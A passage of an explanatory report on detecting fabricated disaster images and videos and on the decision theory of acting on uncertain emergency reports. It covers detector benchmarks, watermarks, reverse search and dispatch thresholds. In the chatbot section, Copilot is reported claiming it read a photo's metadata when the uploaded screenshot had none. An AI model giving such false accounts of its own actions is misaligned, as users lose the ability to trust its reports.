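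RA-Bench contains only video. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) also covers still images, and reports more than 1,000 scans of images, video and audio with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many of the tools quickly spotted a simple ChatGPT picture of two people laughing. They had more trouble with an invented seaside port, possibly because developers train some detectors mainly on faces, for use against fraud. Disaster pictures mostly show streets, water and buildings, so the port result is probably a better guide to how well the tools would detect fake ones.

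Most of the tools also missed AI edits to real photos. For example, they classified a picture of an arrested woman as real, although the White House had altered it before posting it. This weakness matters more in a disaster than the trouble with ports, because someone faking damage to a particular bridge can start from a real photo of it. The tools were better at recognising real images than fake ones, which limits how many genuine photos they would wrongly flag.

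Newer detectors may improve on these results. In summer 2026, Nvidia released a video detector that looks for statistical traces and should work on clips from many generators. The European Broadcasting Union's verification team had mixed results with the demonstration version (EBU, 2026).

### Detectors that learn the wrong clue

A detector can score well by picking up on how researchers built the test. Liang and colleagues found a clear case in Skyra, a vision-language model with extra training in spotting AI video. Skyra receives 16 frames from a clip, each with its time in seconds. When the team changed one generator's fakes from varying lengths to a fixed length of about five seconds, the share that Skyra caught rose from 33.8% to 96.4%.

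The researchers then replaced the times with frame numbers and showed Skyra the same pictures. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of fake and real clips it identified correctly, fell from 68.5% to 54.4%. Guessing would give 50%. In Skyra's training data, ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with whether a clip was real or fake, so the model had probably learned to use the times.

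A photo usually arrives with a caption, so an agency might try to identify fake pictures by checking whether AI wrote their captions. Zhou and Zhan built CrisisFake to test how well software recognises AI-written disaster posts. They took 3,000 human posts from nine disasters and made three more versions of each: the same post with light AI proofreading, a new AI post stating the same facts, and that AI post with some emotion added. The original and proofread posts count as human, and the other two versions count as AI.

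Zhou and Zhan tried fourteen combinations of detection method and language model. Some measured how predictable the wording was, and others asked a model who had written the post. The AUROC (AUC written as a fraction) ranged from 0.402 to 0.517. They then used separate posts to choose thresholds that should wrongly flag no more than 5% of human posts. At its threshold, the best combination caught 3.6% of the AI posts and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the human ones.

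OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, did no better at first, with an AUROC of 0.521. Zhou and Zhan then kept most of the detector unchanged and trained a new final step on disaster posts. The AUROC rose to 0.817, and the retrained detector caught 28.1% of AI posts while wrongly flagging 1.7% of human ones. Its training data included no posts from the nine test disasters, so it hadn't memorised them.

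But some differences between the AI posts and the human posts had nothing to do with who wrote them. While cleaning the data, the researchers deleted invented user names from the AI posts, which left "RT" (for "retweet") with no name after it in 10.8% of them. Almost no human posts had this problem. User names appeared in 42.8% of the original human posts but only 6.1% of the AI posts with the same facts.

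To test how well such surface features work on their own, Zhou and Zhan built a simple classifier that ignored the posts' meaning and used seven features, including stranded "RT"s, hashtags, long dashes and length. It scored 0.784 at telling original human posts from factual AI posts, beating the retrained detector's 0.733. When the researchers removed these markers and retrained the detector, its score on the same task fell to 0.594. The simple classifier gave the most weight to the stranded "RT", which a hoaxer's posts would have no particular reason to contain.

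Across all four versions, the retrained detector still scored 0.735 without the markers, so some usable signal may remain. However, the emotional AI posts were longer than the human ones, and the study did not control for length. All the AI posts also came from one fairly small model, so a detector that does well on them might not recognise posts from another.

### Asking a chatbot

A user can also ask a vision-language model whether a picture is real. The model may look for visible oddities such as a malformed hand, and some chatbots also search the web. This is easy, but few chatbots have a dedicated test for AI generation. An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated".

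Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports a test of seven chatbot models by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers used ten real photos by professional photojournalists, and every model called at least one of them AI-generated. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that such a striking picture would have appeared in the news, and it had found no copy there. Some verdicts changed when the researchers uploaded a screenshot instead of the downloaded file.

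The models also did badly at tracing the photos. Only 14 of 280 answers gave the correct location, date and photographer. Given a photo of a flooded street in Valencia, Grok identified the buildings as Spanish-looking but gave too much weight to a "Venice Beach" T-shirt and placed the flood in Venice. Copilot placed a picture of the Myanmar earthquake at a cathedral in Moscow. Its answer reported reading the photo's metadata and running several image searches, although the uploaded screenshot had no metadata.

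Newer tests found many errors of the opposite kind, in which chatbots failed to identify AI-made videos. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes NewsGuard's test of 20 false videos from OpenAI's generator Sora. NewsGuard removed Sora's visible logo and asked three chatbots two questions about each video. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%, counting the times a chatbot declined to answer. With the logo left in, the failure rates were 30%, 7.5% and zero, respectively, so the chatbots had relied heavily on a label anyone could read. ChatGPT mentioned in only 2.5% of the tests that it couldn't detect AI content.

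In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims they were about to debunk. The reporters counted 39 major errors in five months. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had reached them through a channel for developers. It said the chatbot consistently debunked the same claims on the Gemini website. But Google ran this check after Full Fact contacted it, when the chatbot may have been able to find published fact checks. In the trial itself, several models corrected their answers after a fact check appeared, which suggests that chatbots will be least reliable in the first hours of a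 disaster, before anyone has published one. OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to posts instead of the pictures themselves. The count of 39 doesn't give an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't report how many answers it checked.

These objections do not apply to RA-Bench because the models judged the videos directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ten general-purpose models, with a balanced accuracy of 63.4%. It reached 74.5% on fakes from LTX but only 54.3% on those from Seedance 2.0, one of the most convincing generators. The wording of the prompt greatly affected some of the smaller models. Qwen3.5-4B caught 85.2% of the fakes when asked for a simple verdict but only 5.5% when asked to diagnose several aspects of the clip. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones on fakes from some generators but hardly any better on others.

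### People and software on the same clips

Liang and colleagues also asked 20 people to judge the clips without knowing where they came from. The reviewers correctly identified 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators, whose code anyone can download, but only 52.9% of those from closed-source generators, which companies offer as a service. They identified 40.7% of the clips from Seedance 2.0. They also mislabelled 22.8% of real clips as generated, an error that in an emergency would mean doubting genuine videos.

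The table compares people and software on the same two errors. Gemini's figures depend slightly on the wording of the question, and Skyra's are for one of its two versions.

| Who or what judged the clips | Generated clips called fake | Real clips called fake |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.3% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% to 55% | About a quarter |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.9% to 4.4% | Under 0.8% |
| Skyra, with clip times | 49.5% | 12.6% |
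| Skyra, with frame numbers | 53.6% | 44.6% |
| Seven conventional detectors, on average | About 5% | 5%, by design |

People did slightly better than Gemini on both measures. GPT-5.5 called nearly every clip real, so it rarely rejected a real one. Its scores were more informative than its verdicts, ranking fakes above real clips more often than chance (AUC 62.1%).

A second opinion from software would help most if it caught the fakes that people miss. Gemini caught 34.3% of 633 fakes that five reviewers in a row had labelled real, but it also flagged about a quarter of the matching real clips, so its warning would add little. The reviewers saw silent clips without captions or other context, whereas an emergency officer may know the street or be able to phone somebody who lives there.

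### Watermarks and signed records

Cameras and software can add a watermark or signed record to a file when they make it, so no one has to guess from how the file looks. Google's watermark, SynthID, slightly alters an image in a pattern that people can't see but a matching program can find. The pattern is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026.

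The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The program that makes the file calculates a short code from its contents and signs the code with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. A camera or phone can sign a photo this way when taking it, which produces a signed capture record. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, 2026) outlines ways to protect signing at capture with secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a device's chip.

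Signed records and watermarks complement each other. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), a signed record can hold more detail, but uploads, screenshots and changes of file format can remove it. A watermark holds less information but is more likely to survive these changes.

A watermark is strong evidence when a checker finds one. Google Lens, an image search tool, found Google's SynthID watermark in both of the Afghan earthquake pictures that British newspapers had published. NewsGuard gave Gemini five images from Google's generator without their visible marks. Gemini recognised all five as AI-made, although it had missed most of the Sora videos.

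But a SynthID watermark shows only that Google's AI created or edited the image, not how much it changed. Full Fact therefore couldn't rule out that parts of the Afghan pictures were real. Google had told the charity that it couldn't confirm how, or how much, someone had used AI in an earlier picture of the Los Angeles fires. A resident who uses an AI tool to brighten a dark photo of a collapsed house could leave the same watermark as someone who invents the house. An agency that discarded every marked picture would lose some true reports.

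A signed capture record has a similar limit. It can show that a certain phone took the photo and that nobody has altered the file since, but the caption may still be false, or the photographer may have pointed the phone at a picture of something else.

### Why a missing mark proves little

A picture without a watermark may still be AI-generated. Some generators don't add one, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that the developers of many AI image tools have little incentive to adopt such marks. The picture may also have been made before its generator began adding them, or it may carry a mark that the checker can't read. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, warns that a "not detected" result doesn't rule out another company's model. According to EBU, OpenAI's public checker couldn't handle video as of summer 2026.

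Ordinary handling, such as cropping, can also weaken a mark. In July 2026, Reuters tested Meta's checker on 40 images from Meta's own generator. It recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 fakes come from generators that add a watermark, and that a checker finds the watermark in 40 of those 60. Catching 40 fakes is useful, but the remaining 60 of the 100 have no watermark the checker can detect, and neither do almost all genuine photos. An officer who treated every image without a detected watermark as authentic would accept those 60 fakes.

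New laws should increase the number of marked pictures. Since 2 August 2026, California has required any AI provider accessible in the state with at least a million users to offer a public detector for its own output. In the European Union, providers had until 2 December to make their content detectable in some way. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) describes a code of practical steps for complying. The 82 signatories to the part on detectability agreed to build detectors.

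Early compliance was patchy. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, an audit with the human rights group WITNESS, covered 13 large providers in August 2026. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

Social media platforms also promise to read these marks and label AI content. In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported on more than 200 AI images and videos that its reporter had posted to five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 out of 105, so an officer can infer almost nothing about how an Instagram photo was made from the lack of an AI label.

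### Searching for an earlier copy

Reverse image search tools, such as Google's image search and TinEye, look for other copies of a picture. They work much like the perceptual hashing that disaster researchers use to remove duplicates, but they compare the picture's fingerprint with those of a far larger collection of indexed images.

Searching for earlier copies of an image is the best of the four approaches for misattributed images. It can give a conclusive answer, because a photo that was online last year can't show this morning's flood. A search can also find the source of some fabrications. If someone has added damage to an old photo of a bridge, or used the photo as the first frame of a fake video, the search may find the undamaged original.

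The method fails when there is no earlier copy to find. A photo a resident took ten minutes ago has none, and neither does a picture generated ten minutes ago. GPT-5 wrongly treated the lack of a match for the Gaza photo as a sign of fakery. A search engine may also not have indexed the earlier copy, especially if someone posted it in a private group. If the only other copies are a few minutes old, they show that the picture is spreading but not whether it is true.

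When asked to trace a photo, most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test described it in words and searched for the description, which many other photos could fit, instead of searching for the image itself. One attributed a kitchen's collapsed ceiling to shelling in Ukraine, when an earthquake in Morocco had caused the damage. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real image search and did better than the others, but it correctly traced only a little over a quarter of the photos.

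Chatbots can help when there is no earlier copy of the image. Most of the models could read out-of-focus signs in a photo of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact location. A reviewer can check clues like these against a map. Foeke Postma, a Bellingcat researcher, told Columbia Journalism Review that he uses such models to interpret details he might otherwise miss.

### A real place in a false picture

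Matching an image to an exact location doesn't prove the image is real. If someone edits a hole into a photo of Carlisle Bridge, geolocation software should still match it to Carlisle Bridge, because the river and the buildings behind it are unchanged. Every fake in RA-Bench began with a frame from a real scene, so many of them would probably pass a location check too.

Better geolocation wouldn't solve this. A system that locates disaster photos has to tolerate damage that its reference images don't show. Yin and colleagues told their models to ignore the damage when comparing a photo with a street-level view. That is the right instruction for finding a flooded street, but it excludes the part of the picture that a hoaxer would have changed.

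A location check can still catch misattributed images, such as a photo whose caption names one town when the buildings are clearly in another. The fake satellite image of an American radar in Qatar failed this check because it showed a base in Bahrain. But an old photo passes if it shows the right street.

Suppose a railway controller receives one of four pictures showing a hole in the same bridge. This table gives the result each check would produce if it worked perfectly.

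| Picture | Location check | Reverse image search | Test for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, genuine photo of a real hole | Matches | No earlier copy | Negative |
| Genuine photo of an old hole, since repaired | Matches | Finds the old photo, if it is online | Negative |
| Old photo of the bridge with a hole added by AI | Matches | Finds the original, if it is online | Positive |
| New photo of the bridge with a hole added by hand | Matches | No earlier copy | Negative |

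The genuine photo and the hand-edited one give the same result on all three checks. A signed capture record could distinguish them, but only if the photographer's phone had created one and the record was still intact when the photo reached the controller. Otherwise the controller needs corroboration, such as a CCTV view of the bridge.

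## What a wrong decision costs

A railway controller with a picture of a broken bridge has to decide whether to act before anyone can tell whether the picture is real. To decide well, the controller needs only a rough idea of how likely the report is to be true, how much would be lost by acting, and how much harm acting would prevent. The numbers in the worked examples are invented for illustration, except where the text names a source.

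### Acting on a single report

Suppose a resident's photo shows a family trapped by floodwater. Sending a boat costs c, whether or not the family is there. If the report is true, the boat prevents harm H. If the probability that it is true is p, the boat prevents pH of harm on average, so sending it is worthwhile when

pH > c, or p > c/H

If the harm is 100 times the cost of the trip (H = 100c), a 1% chance that the photo is real is enough to justify sending the boat. An officer could therefore be right to send it even while believing that the photo is almost certainly fake.

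Weather forecasters have used this reasoning for decades. *Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) compares always preparing for a hazard, which costs C every time, with never preparing, which costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the hazard and L is the loss when it strikes. The two policies break even when C = pL, which is the same threshold. The paper notes that losses are hard to estimate, but that only the ratio of cost to loss affects the choice. A duty officer therefore only needs to judge whether leaving the family there would be ten times or a thousand times as bad as a wasted trip, without putting a price on a life.

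Some industries set a monetary value on preventing a death. *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*, from the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, describe a "Value of Preventing a Fatality" that its members use when weighing the costs and benefits of safety decisions.

A wasted trip can cost more than fuel and wages. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast-based financing*, a proposal for releasing aid money before a forecast disaster, add an extra cost for acting in vain. It covers damage to the agency's reputation, the work of packing supplies away again, and the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop believing warnings. If this extra cost is k, the officer should act when

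p > (c + k)/(H + k)

With H = 100c and k = 5c, the threshold rises from 1% to 5.7%.

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues cite research in which British emergency responders regarded raising awareness as the only feasible action if less than 70% of their actions would prove worthwhile. In the areas studied, flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories, or 25%. If H were 100c, a 70% threshold would make sense only if each action in vain caused an additional loss of 230c. H was probably much smaller for many of the actions the responders had in mind. Less is at stake in putting out sandbags for a flood that may cause little damage than in sending a boat to a family on a roof.

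Aid organisations already spend large sums under threshold rules. Schemes that pay out on forecasts released $111 million in 2024 and reached 17 million people, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute. Forecasters can look up how often a given forecast has come true, but emergency agencies have no comparable record for public photos, so an officer's estimate of p is closer to a guess.

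### Was stopping the trains a mistake?

The stoppage at Carlisle Bridge was a false alarm, since the bridge was intact. Whether stopping the trains was a bad decision depends on what the controller knew that night, how much harm the stoppage caused, and what a broken bridge could have done to a train.

Network Rail doesn't appear to have published the cost, but its figures for vehicles hitting railway bridges give a rough guide. Network Rail's *A vehicle hits a rail bridge every five hours* (2025) reports 1,666 strikes between April 2024 and March 2025. They caused 186,384 minutes of delay and cost the industry about £12 million in delays and cancellations, or about £7,200 per strike and £64 per minute of delay. Trespassing on the railway costs a similar amount per incident. A ministerial answer in Moylan's *Written Question* gives 13,921 incidents in 2025/26 and an estimated delay cost of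 £85.5 million, or about £6,100 per incident.

The Carlisle Bridge hoax delayed 32 services over about an hour and a half. If each had lost the full 90 minutes, the delays would total 2,880 minutes, or about £185,000 at the bridge-strike rate. That estimate is probably too high. In a BBC report excerpted on Hacker News by the user defrost, the railway expert Tony Miles said the services at that hour were mainly freight and sleeper trains, so very few passengers would have been affected. Sleeper trains generally run slowly and can make up lost time. Miles thought the larger impact came from sending a team to check the bridge, which could disrupt the team's other work for days.

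Suppose stopping the trains would prevent an average of £20 million of harm if the bridge were broken. If c is £185,000, the high estimate, the controller should stop the trains when the chance of a broken bridge is above 0.9%. If c is £7,200, the cost of an average bridge strike, the threshold falls to about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,800.

The chance that the damage was real was probably small, since the earthquake was weak and nobody had reported any other damage. But so soon after a real earthquake, a controller could reasonably have put the chance above 1 in 100, and hardly anyone could have been confident that it was below 1 in 2,800.

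The controller also didn't have to commit to a 90-minute stoppage at the start. Holding three trains for ten minutes each while someone checks a camera costs about £1,900 at the bridge-strike rate, and a 1 in 10,000 chance would justify it. Whether to keep the trains stopped then depends on what the camera shows. According to Lord Hendy, Network Rail's protocols already work this way.

Stopping the trains was therefore a sound decision, and any mistake was in how long they stayed stopped. After a bridge strike, Network Rail typically has trains moving again within an hour of the first call. The Carlisle stoppage took about half an hour longer. Nothing published shows whether a camera covered the part that appeared damaged in the picture, or how long the inspectors took to arrive, so it is hard to say whether a faster check was possible.

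British law also allows railway companies to weigh costs. It requires them to do what is "reasonably practicable" to control risks, as the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the industry's regulator, explains in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*. Closing a line for a day over every anonymous picture would go well beyond a ten-minute stop.

### When to check first

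An officer can often check a report instead of acting on it or ignoring it. Suppose the check is always right and costs v. If the report is true, checking also delays help, which causes additional harm D.

Acting at once costs c. Checking first costs v, plus c + D if the report is true, which gives an average of v + p(c + D). Checking first is therefore the better choice when

v + pD < (1 − p)c

The left side is the cost of checking and the expected harm from the delay. The right side is the expected saving from the trips to false reports that the officer avoids.

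In both cases below, a boat costs £1,000, a check costs £50, and leaving the people without any help would cause £100,000 of harm. In the first, a photo shows a couple upstairs in a flooded house. The water has stopped rising and they have food, so an hour's wait matters little. In the second, a photo shows people on a roof with the water still rising.

| | Couple upstairs | People on a roof |
|---|---|---|
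| Chance that the report is true (p) | 10% | 50% |
| Harm from the delay if it is true (D) | £500 | £10,000 |
| Price of checking plus expected harm (v + pD) | £100 | £5,050 |
| Expected saving on wasted trips ((1 − p)c) | £900 | £500 |
| Better choice | Check first | Send the boat at once |

Checking must also cost less on average than ignoring the report, which costs pH. It does when p is greater than v/(H − c − D). For the couple upstairs, that is about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Without a check, the officer could ignore any report with less than a 1% chance of being true. With a £50 check available, reports well below that level are worth checking.

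Medicine has had a version of this rule since Pauker and Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below one threshold, treats without further testing if it is above a second, and tests only between the two. The upper threshold is 63% for the couple upstairs but 8.6% for the people on the roof, because waiting is much more dangerous for them. Phoning a neighbour could therefore be worthwhile for the couple but a mistake for the people on the roof, even if both photos were equally believable.

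Real checks make mistakes, and a check is useful only if its result could change the decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the people on the roof are there, and that the photo is genuine if they are and fabricated if they aren't. A detector catches 70% of fabricated photos and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. If it flags this photo, the chance that the report is true falls from 20% to 3.4%. That is still above the 1% threshold, so the officer should send the boat anyway, and waiting for the detector would have achieved nothing. A camera that clearly shows an empty roof could change the decision.

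Detectors usually produce a score, and reducing it to a yes or no discards information. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that treating a graded medical test as a yes-or-no result leads doctors to undervalue testing, because the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. By the same logic, a score that genuine photos almost never receive might justify holding back a rescue boat, even if an ordinary flag might not. An agency would need reliable figures on such scores for disaster photos, but the detectors tested on crisis footage did little better than chance.

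### Twenty teams and fifty requests

The 1% rule assumes that a boat is available. In a large disaster, there may be more requests than boats, so a team that goes to an empty house arrives later somewhere else.

Suppose an agency has 20 teams and receives 40 genuine requests and 10 fabricated ones that it can't tell apart. If it chooses at random, the teams' first trips will reach, on average, 16 people who asked for help, instead of the 20 they would reach without the fakes. Most of the harm falls on the four who wait longer. With 50 teams, everyone would get help at once, and the fakes would only waste ten trips.

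When teams are scarce, the officer should compare reports with one another, not with a fixed threshold. If everyone trapped faces the same danger and each trip takes equally long, a 30% chance that five people are trapped should take priority over a 90% chance that one person is, because the first trip would reach 1.5 people on average and the second 0.9. A boat should therefore sometimes go to the place shown in a photo with a doubtful history before the place shown in a well-confirmed one.

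Operations researchers have studied how much of a scarce fleet to commit to unconfirmed requests. *Evaluating the Impact of Incorporating Information from Social Media Streams*, by Milburn and Wardell, models relief vehicles serving both verified requests, such as those from damage-assessment teams, and unverified ones from social media. The driver learns whether an unverified request is accurate only on arrival. Including unverified requests can only lengthen the average wait or reduce the number of people served if all of them are false, but if all are true, the people left out must wait until someone finds them by other means, if anyone does.

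Their definition of an inaccurate request is much wider than fabrication. It includes requests that a detector of fabricated images would not catch, such as those that give the wrong address for a real need, give the wrong number of people, or report a need that another team has already met.

Real disasters fall between the two extremes. *The Traveling Salesman Problem with Imperfect Information* (Kirac, Milburn and Wardell, 2015) varies the accuracy and number of reports and compares total response times with and without them. *A general framework for assessing the value of social data* (Kirac and Milburn, 2018) makes a similar comparison for supply deliveries, using real social media data from the 2010 Haiti earthquake. Both are computer studies of routes, so they can show when a policy would help in theory but not whether dispatchers would follow it. *Integrating uncertain user-generated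 demand data when locating facilities* compares three strategies for using unverified reports to choose relief distribution sites. The effects of a bad site choice can last longer than those of a wasted boat trip, because moving a site takes time.

The harm done by a strict confirmation rule also depends on the number of verified requests, and is greatest when teams are waiting for work. If the agency with 20 teams had 15 verified requests, it could send the other five teams to unverified ones and reach four more people on average, at the proportions above. Requiring confirmation would leave those five teams idle. If the agency had 30 verified requests of equal urgency, each team sent to an unverified request would do less good on average than one sent to a verified request.

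Now suppose the agency runs the 50 requests through a filter that removes 70% of the fakes and 10% of the genuine requests. It removes seven fakes and four genuine requests, leaving 36 genuine requests and three fakes. The 20 teams now reach about 18.5 genuine requests first, up from 16. But nobody will go to the four genuine requests that were removed unless those people reach the agency some other way.

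Moving the flagged requests to the back of the queue would give the same result for the first 20 trips without abandoning anyone. After a second round of trips, the teams would have reached about 36 of the 40 genuine requests, compared with 32 if they had chosen at random. The four people whose requests were wrongly flagged would still be worse off than under random selection, because their chance of getting one of the first 20 teams would fall from 40% to zero.

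The improvement also depends on a good filter. On the crisis videos in RA-Bench, seven conventional detectors flagged about 5% of the fakes and 5% of the real clips. A filter like that would remove two genuine requests and, on average, half a fake one. Genuine requests would still make up 80% of the queue, so the teams would still reach 16 of them first, and discarding the two genuine requests would have brought no benefit.

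### What a flag means when fakes are rare

The queue had one fake for every four genuine requests, but fabricated images may be much rarer in a typical collection. Nobody has counted them in what agencies receive. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) provides loosely related figures from two existing datasets of Reddit posts. In these, 694 of 12,301 posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton (5.6%) and 471 of 9,456 posts about the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires (5.0%) were labeled as containing false information. The labels cover false claims of any kind, mostly unrelated to where rescuers should go, so the share of fabricated images could be very different.

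If 50 of 1,000 images are fabricated, the detector from the queue example, which flags 70% of fakes and 10% of genuine images, will flag 35 fakes and 95 of the 950 genuine images. Only 27% of those 130 flags are correct. The flags are less reliable than in the queue example because there are so many more genuine images for the detector to flag by mistake.

| Fabricated images in 1,000 | Fakes flagged | Genuine images flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
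|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 200 | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 88% |

If 50 of 1,000 images are fake, a flagged image still has a 73% chance of being genuine. A genuine image may show nothing urgent, but if it shows someone in danger, 73% is far above the 1% chance at which sending a boat becomes worthwhile. Deleting flagged images would therefore be hard to defend. The flag could still help an agency decide which images to check more closely, since 27% of flagged images are fake, compared with 5% of all images.

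The unflagged images also become more reliable. Of the 870 that pass, 15 (1.7%) are fabricated. A manager drawing a rough damage map might accept that rate, but an officer sending a crew into a collapsed building would still want to check the individual photo.

Deleting a whole post because part of it is false can also destroy useful information. Yao and colleagues retrieved 521 of the false hurricane posts and extracted 914 false claims from them, or about 1.75 per post. They warn that labelling a whole post true or false hides cases where it contains both true and false claims. For example, a post could include a fabricated picture of a collapsed bridge and the correct address of an injured neighbour.

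Yao and colleagues also rate false claims by how believable they are and how much harm they would do if people believed them. In one of their examples, a false claim that survivors must repay $750 in FEMA assistance could discourage people from applying for money they need. A claim that nobody organises the naming of hurricanes is just as false but does little harm. Large language models given examples of human ratings matched people's judgments better than older text classifiers did. An agency with time to investigate only ten suspicious images could use a similar scheme to choose them. It would need its own definition of harm, though, since a claim that misleads the public about aid money may never reach a dispatcher.

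### What the simple model leaves out

The model treats each report as independent, but one person can send many. Suppose a bridge has a 20% chance of being out, based on one photo, and a second photo from another resident is ten times as likely to appear if the bridge is out as if it isn't. The second photo raises the chance to 71%. If the same hoaxer made both photos, the chance should stay at about 20%. An officer who counts photos without checking where they came from can greatly overestimate the chance that the bridge is out.

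The same ten fakes do more harm if someone sends them all before the 40 genuine requests arrive. If the agency works in order of arrival, its teams waste ten of their first 20 trips and reach ten people on those trips instead of 16.

One fake can also affect many decisions. Zhou and Zhan warn that fabricated reports of collapsed bridges or blocked evacuation routes could distort the maps that planners use to judge which places crews can reach. If a false road closure adds 15 minutes to each of 30 trips, the total is seven and a half extra hours of driving, even if nobody visits the road in the picture.

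A hoaxer can also exploit the threshold to make an agency miss a true report, without sending a crew to the wrong place. Suppose that an agency normally receives 50 reports, one of which is true. Each has a 2% chance of being true, so under the 1% rule the agency should act on all of them. If a hoaxer adds 150 false reports, the chance falls to 0.5%, and the agency should ignore all 200, including the true one. The agency could instead check the reports before deciding. At £50 each, checks are worthwhile for reports with a chance as low as 1 in 2,000, as long as somebody has time to check all 200.

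Even without hoaxes, a sound rule can look wrong for a long time. If an agency acts on 100 unrelated reports, each with a 1% chance of being true, there is a 37% chance all will be false. MacLeod and colleagues found a similar problem with seasonal forecasts, where a sound policy could take more than a decade to show a clear benefit. Emergency services make decisions far more often than once a season, but a manager could still have to defend the budget after 100 wasted trips and no rescues.

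Public trust may run out sooner. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues describe how farmers in southern Africa planted less in 1998 because forecasters expected El Niño to bring a drought. The drought didn't come, and the public backlash showed that many people had taken a raised chance of drought as a firm prediction. A fabricated picture can reduce trust in the same way if an agency passes it on as a warning. Officials in Daejeon responded to a fake picture of Neukgu, an escaped wolf, by sending an emergency text message to the whole city and showing the picture at a press briefing, according to PetaPixel's *Man Arrested Over AI Image of Wolf That Escaped From Korean Zoo* (2026). Residents who later learn that the picture was fake may pay less attention to the next message, which could be about a flood. The effect on each resident may be tiny, but it could add up across a city.

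### Who pays for each mistake

The model adds up all the costs as if they fell on one person. In practice, the person who decides often bears little of the harm, and a different person bears it in each case.

| Mistake | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Acting on a false report, with teams to spare | The agency and whoever funds it |
| Acting on a false report when teams are scarce | People elsewhere who wait longer |
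| Ignoring a true report | The people who needed help |
| Wrongly flagging a genuine photo | The person who sent it, and anyone it shows in danger |
| Stopping trains for a hoax | Passengers, freight customers, taxpayers and the inspection team |

Fear of blame can keep officials from making the decision that would do the most good. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues write that people who act on a warning are considered culpable if the hazard never arrives, so many employees hesitate to act without complete certainty. A wasted trip has a known cost and can be traced to whoever ordered it, while the harm from an ignored photo may never be discovered because nobody visits the address. In other jobs, fear of blame encourages people to act on a warning. A rail controller who let a train run onto a broken bridge would face far more serious questions than one who delayed 32 services.

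One remedy is to agree on the threshold beforehand. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues propose written procedures that specify the forecast, the action, its cost and the person responsible, and they accept that some actions will be in vain. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre likewise tells partners that they will sometimes act early for an event that never happens. An emergency agency could agree on a similar threshold for photos, so that an officer who sends a boat on a 5% chance and finds an empty house has followed the plan.

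The person who makes a fake usually pays the least for it. Generating the Carlisle Bridge picture probably cost almost nothing, while the stoppage may have cost thousands of pounds or more. A Network Rail spokesperson told the BBC, in a statement repeated by 1News, that such hoaxes cause unnecessary delays "at a cost to the taxpayer" and add to the workload of front-line teams.

Recovering the money requires first identifying the person responsible for the picture. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, reports that two weeks after the stoppage, the picture's exact origin was still unverified and nobody had opened a formal investigation. CMS considers it an open question who should pay for precautionary shutdowns, inspections and refunds when misinformation triggers them.

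The Star reports that South Korean police found the man who made the wolf picture and arrested him on charges of obstructing official duties by deception. Such charges may deter people who make fakes for fun, but they don't give searchers back the time they lost, and they would do little to deter someone who posts from another country or works for a party to a war.

Responsibility is also harder to assign once other people pass a picture on. Daejeon's city government shared the wolf picture too, presumably because officials believed it. Punishing people who forward false pictures in good faith could discourage reports of real emergencies. For example, a resident might not send an official a neighbour's photo of a flooded house without being sure it is genuine. At a 1% threshold, an agency needs uncertain reports like that one. It would make more sense to reserve penalties for people who knew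 the picture was false.

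## Human review and rules for deployment

Arresting a hoaxer doesn't help a crew that has already driven to a street that isn't flooded, so an agency has to catch most mistakes itself, with the staff it has that day. How many it catches depends on which of the software's outputs staff review and how carefully.

### 10,000 images and 333 hours

If 10,000 public images arrive evenly over a day and a person needs two minutes to check the software's output for each one, checking them all takes about 333 hours. That requires 14 people on duty around the clock, or 42 eight-hour shifts.

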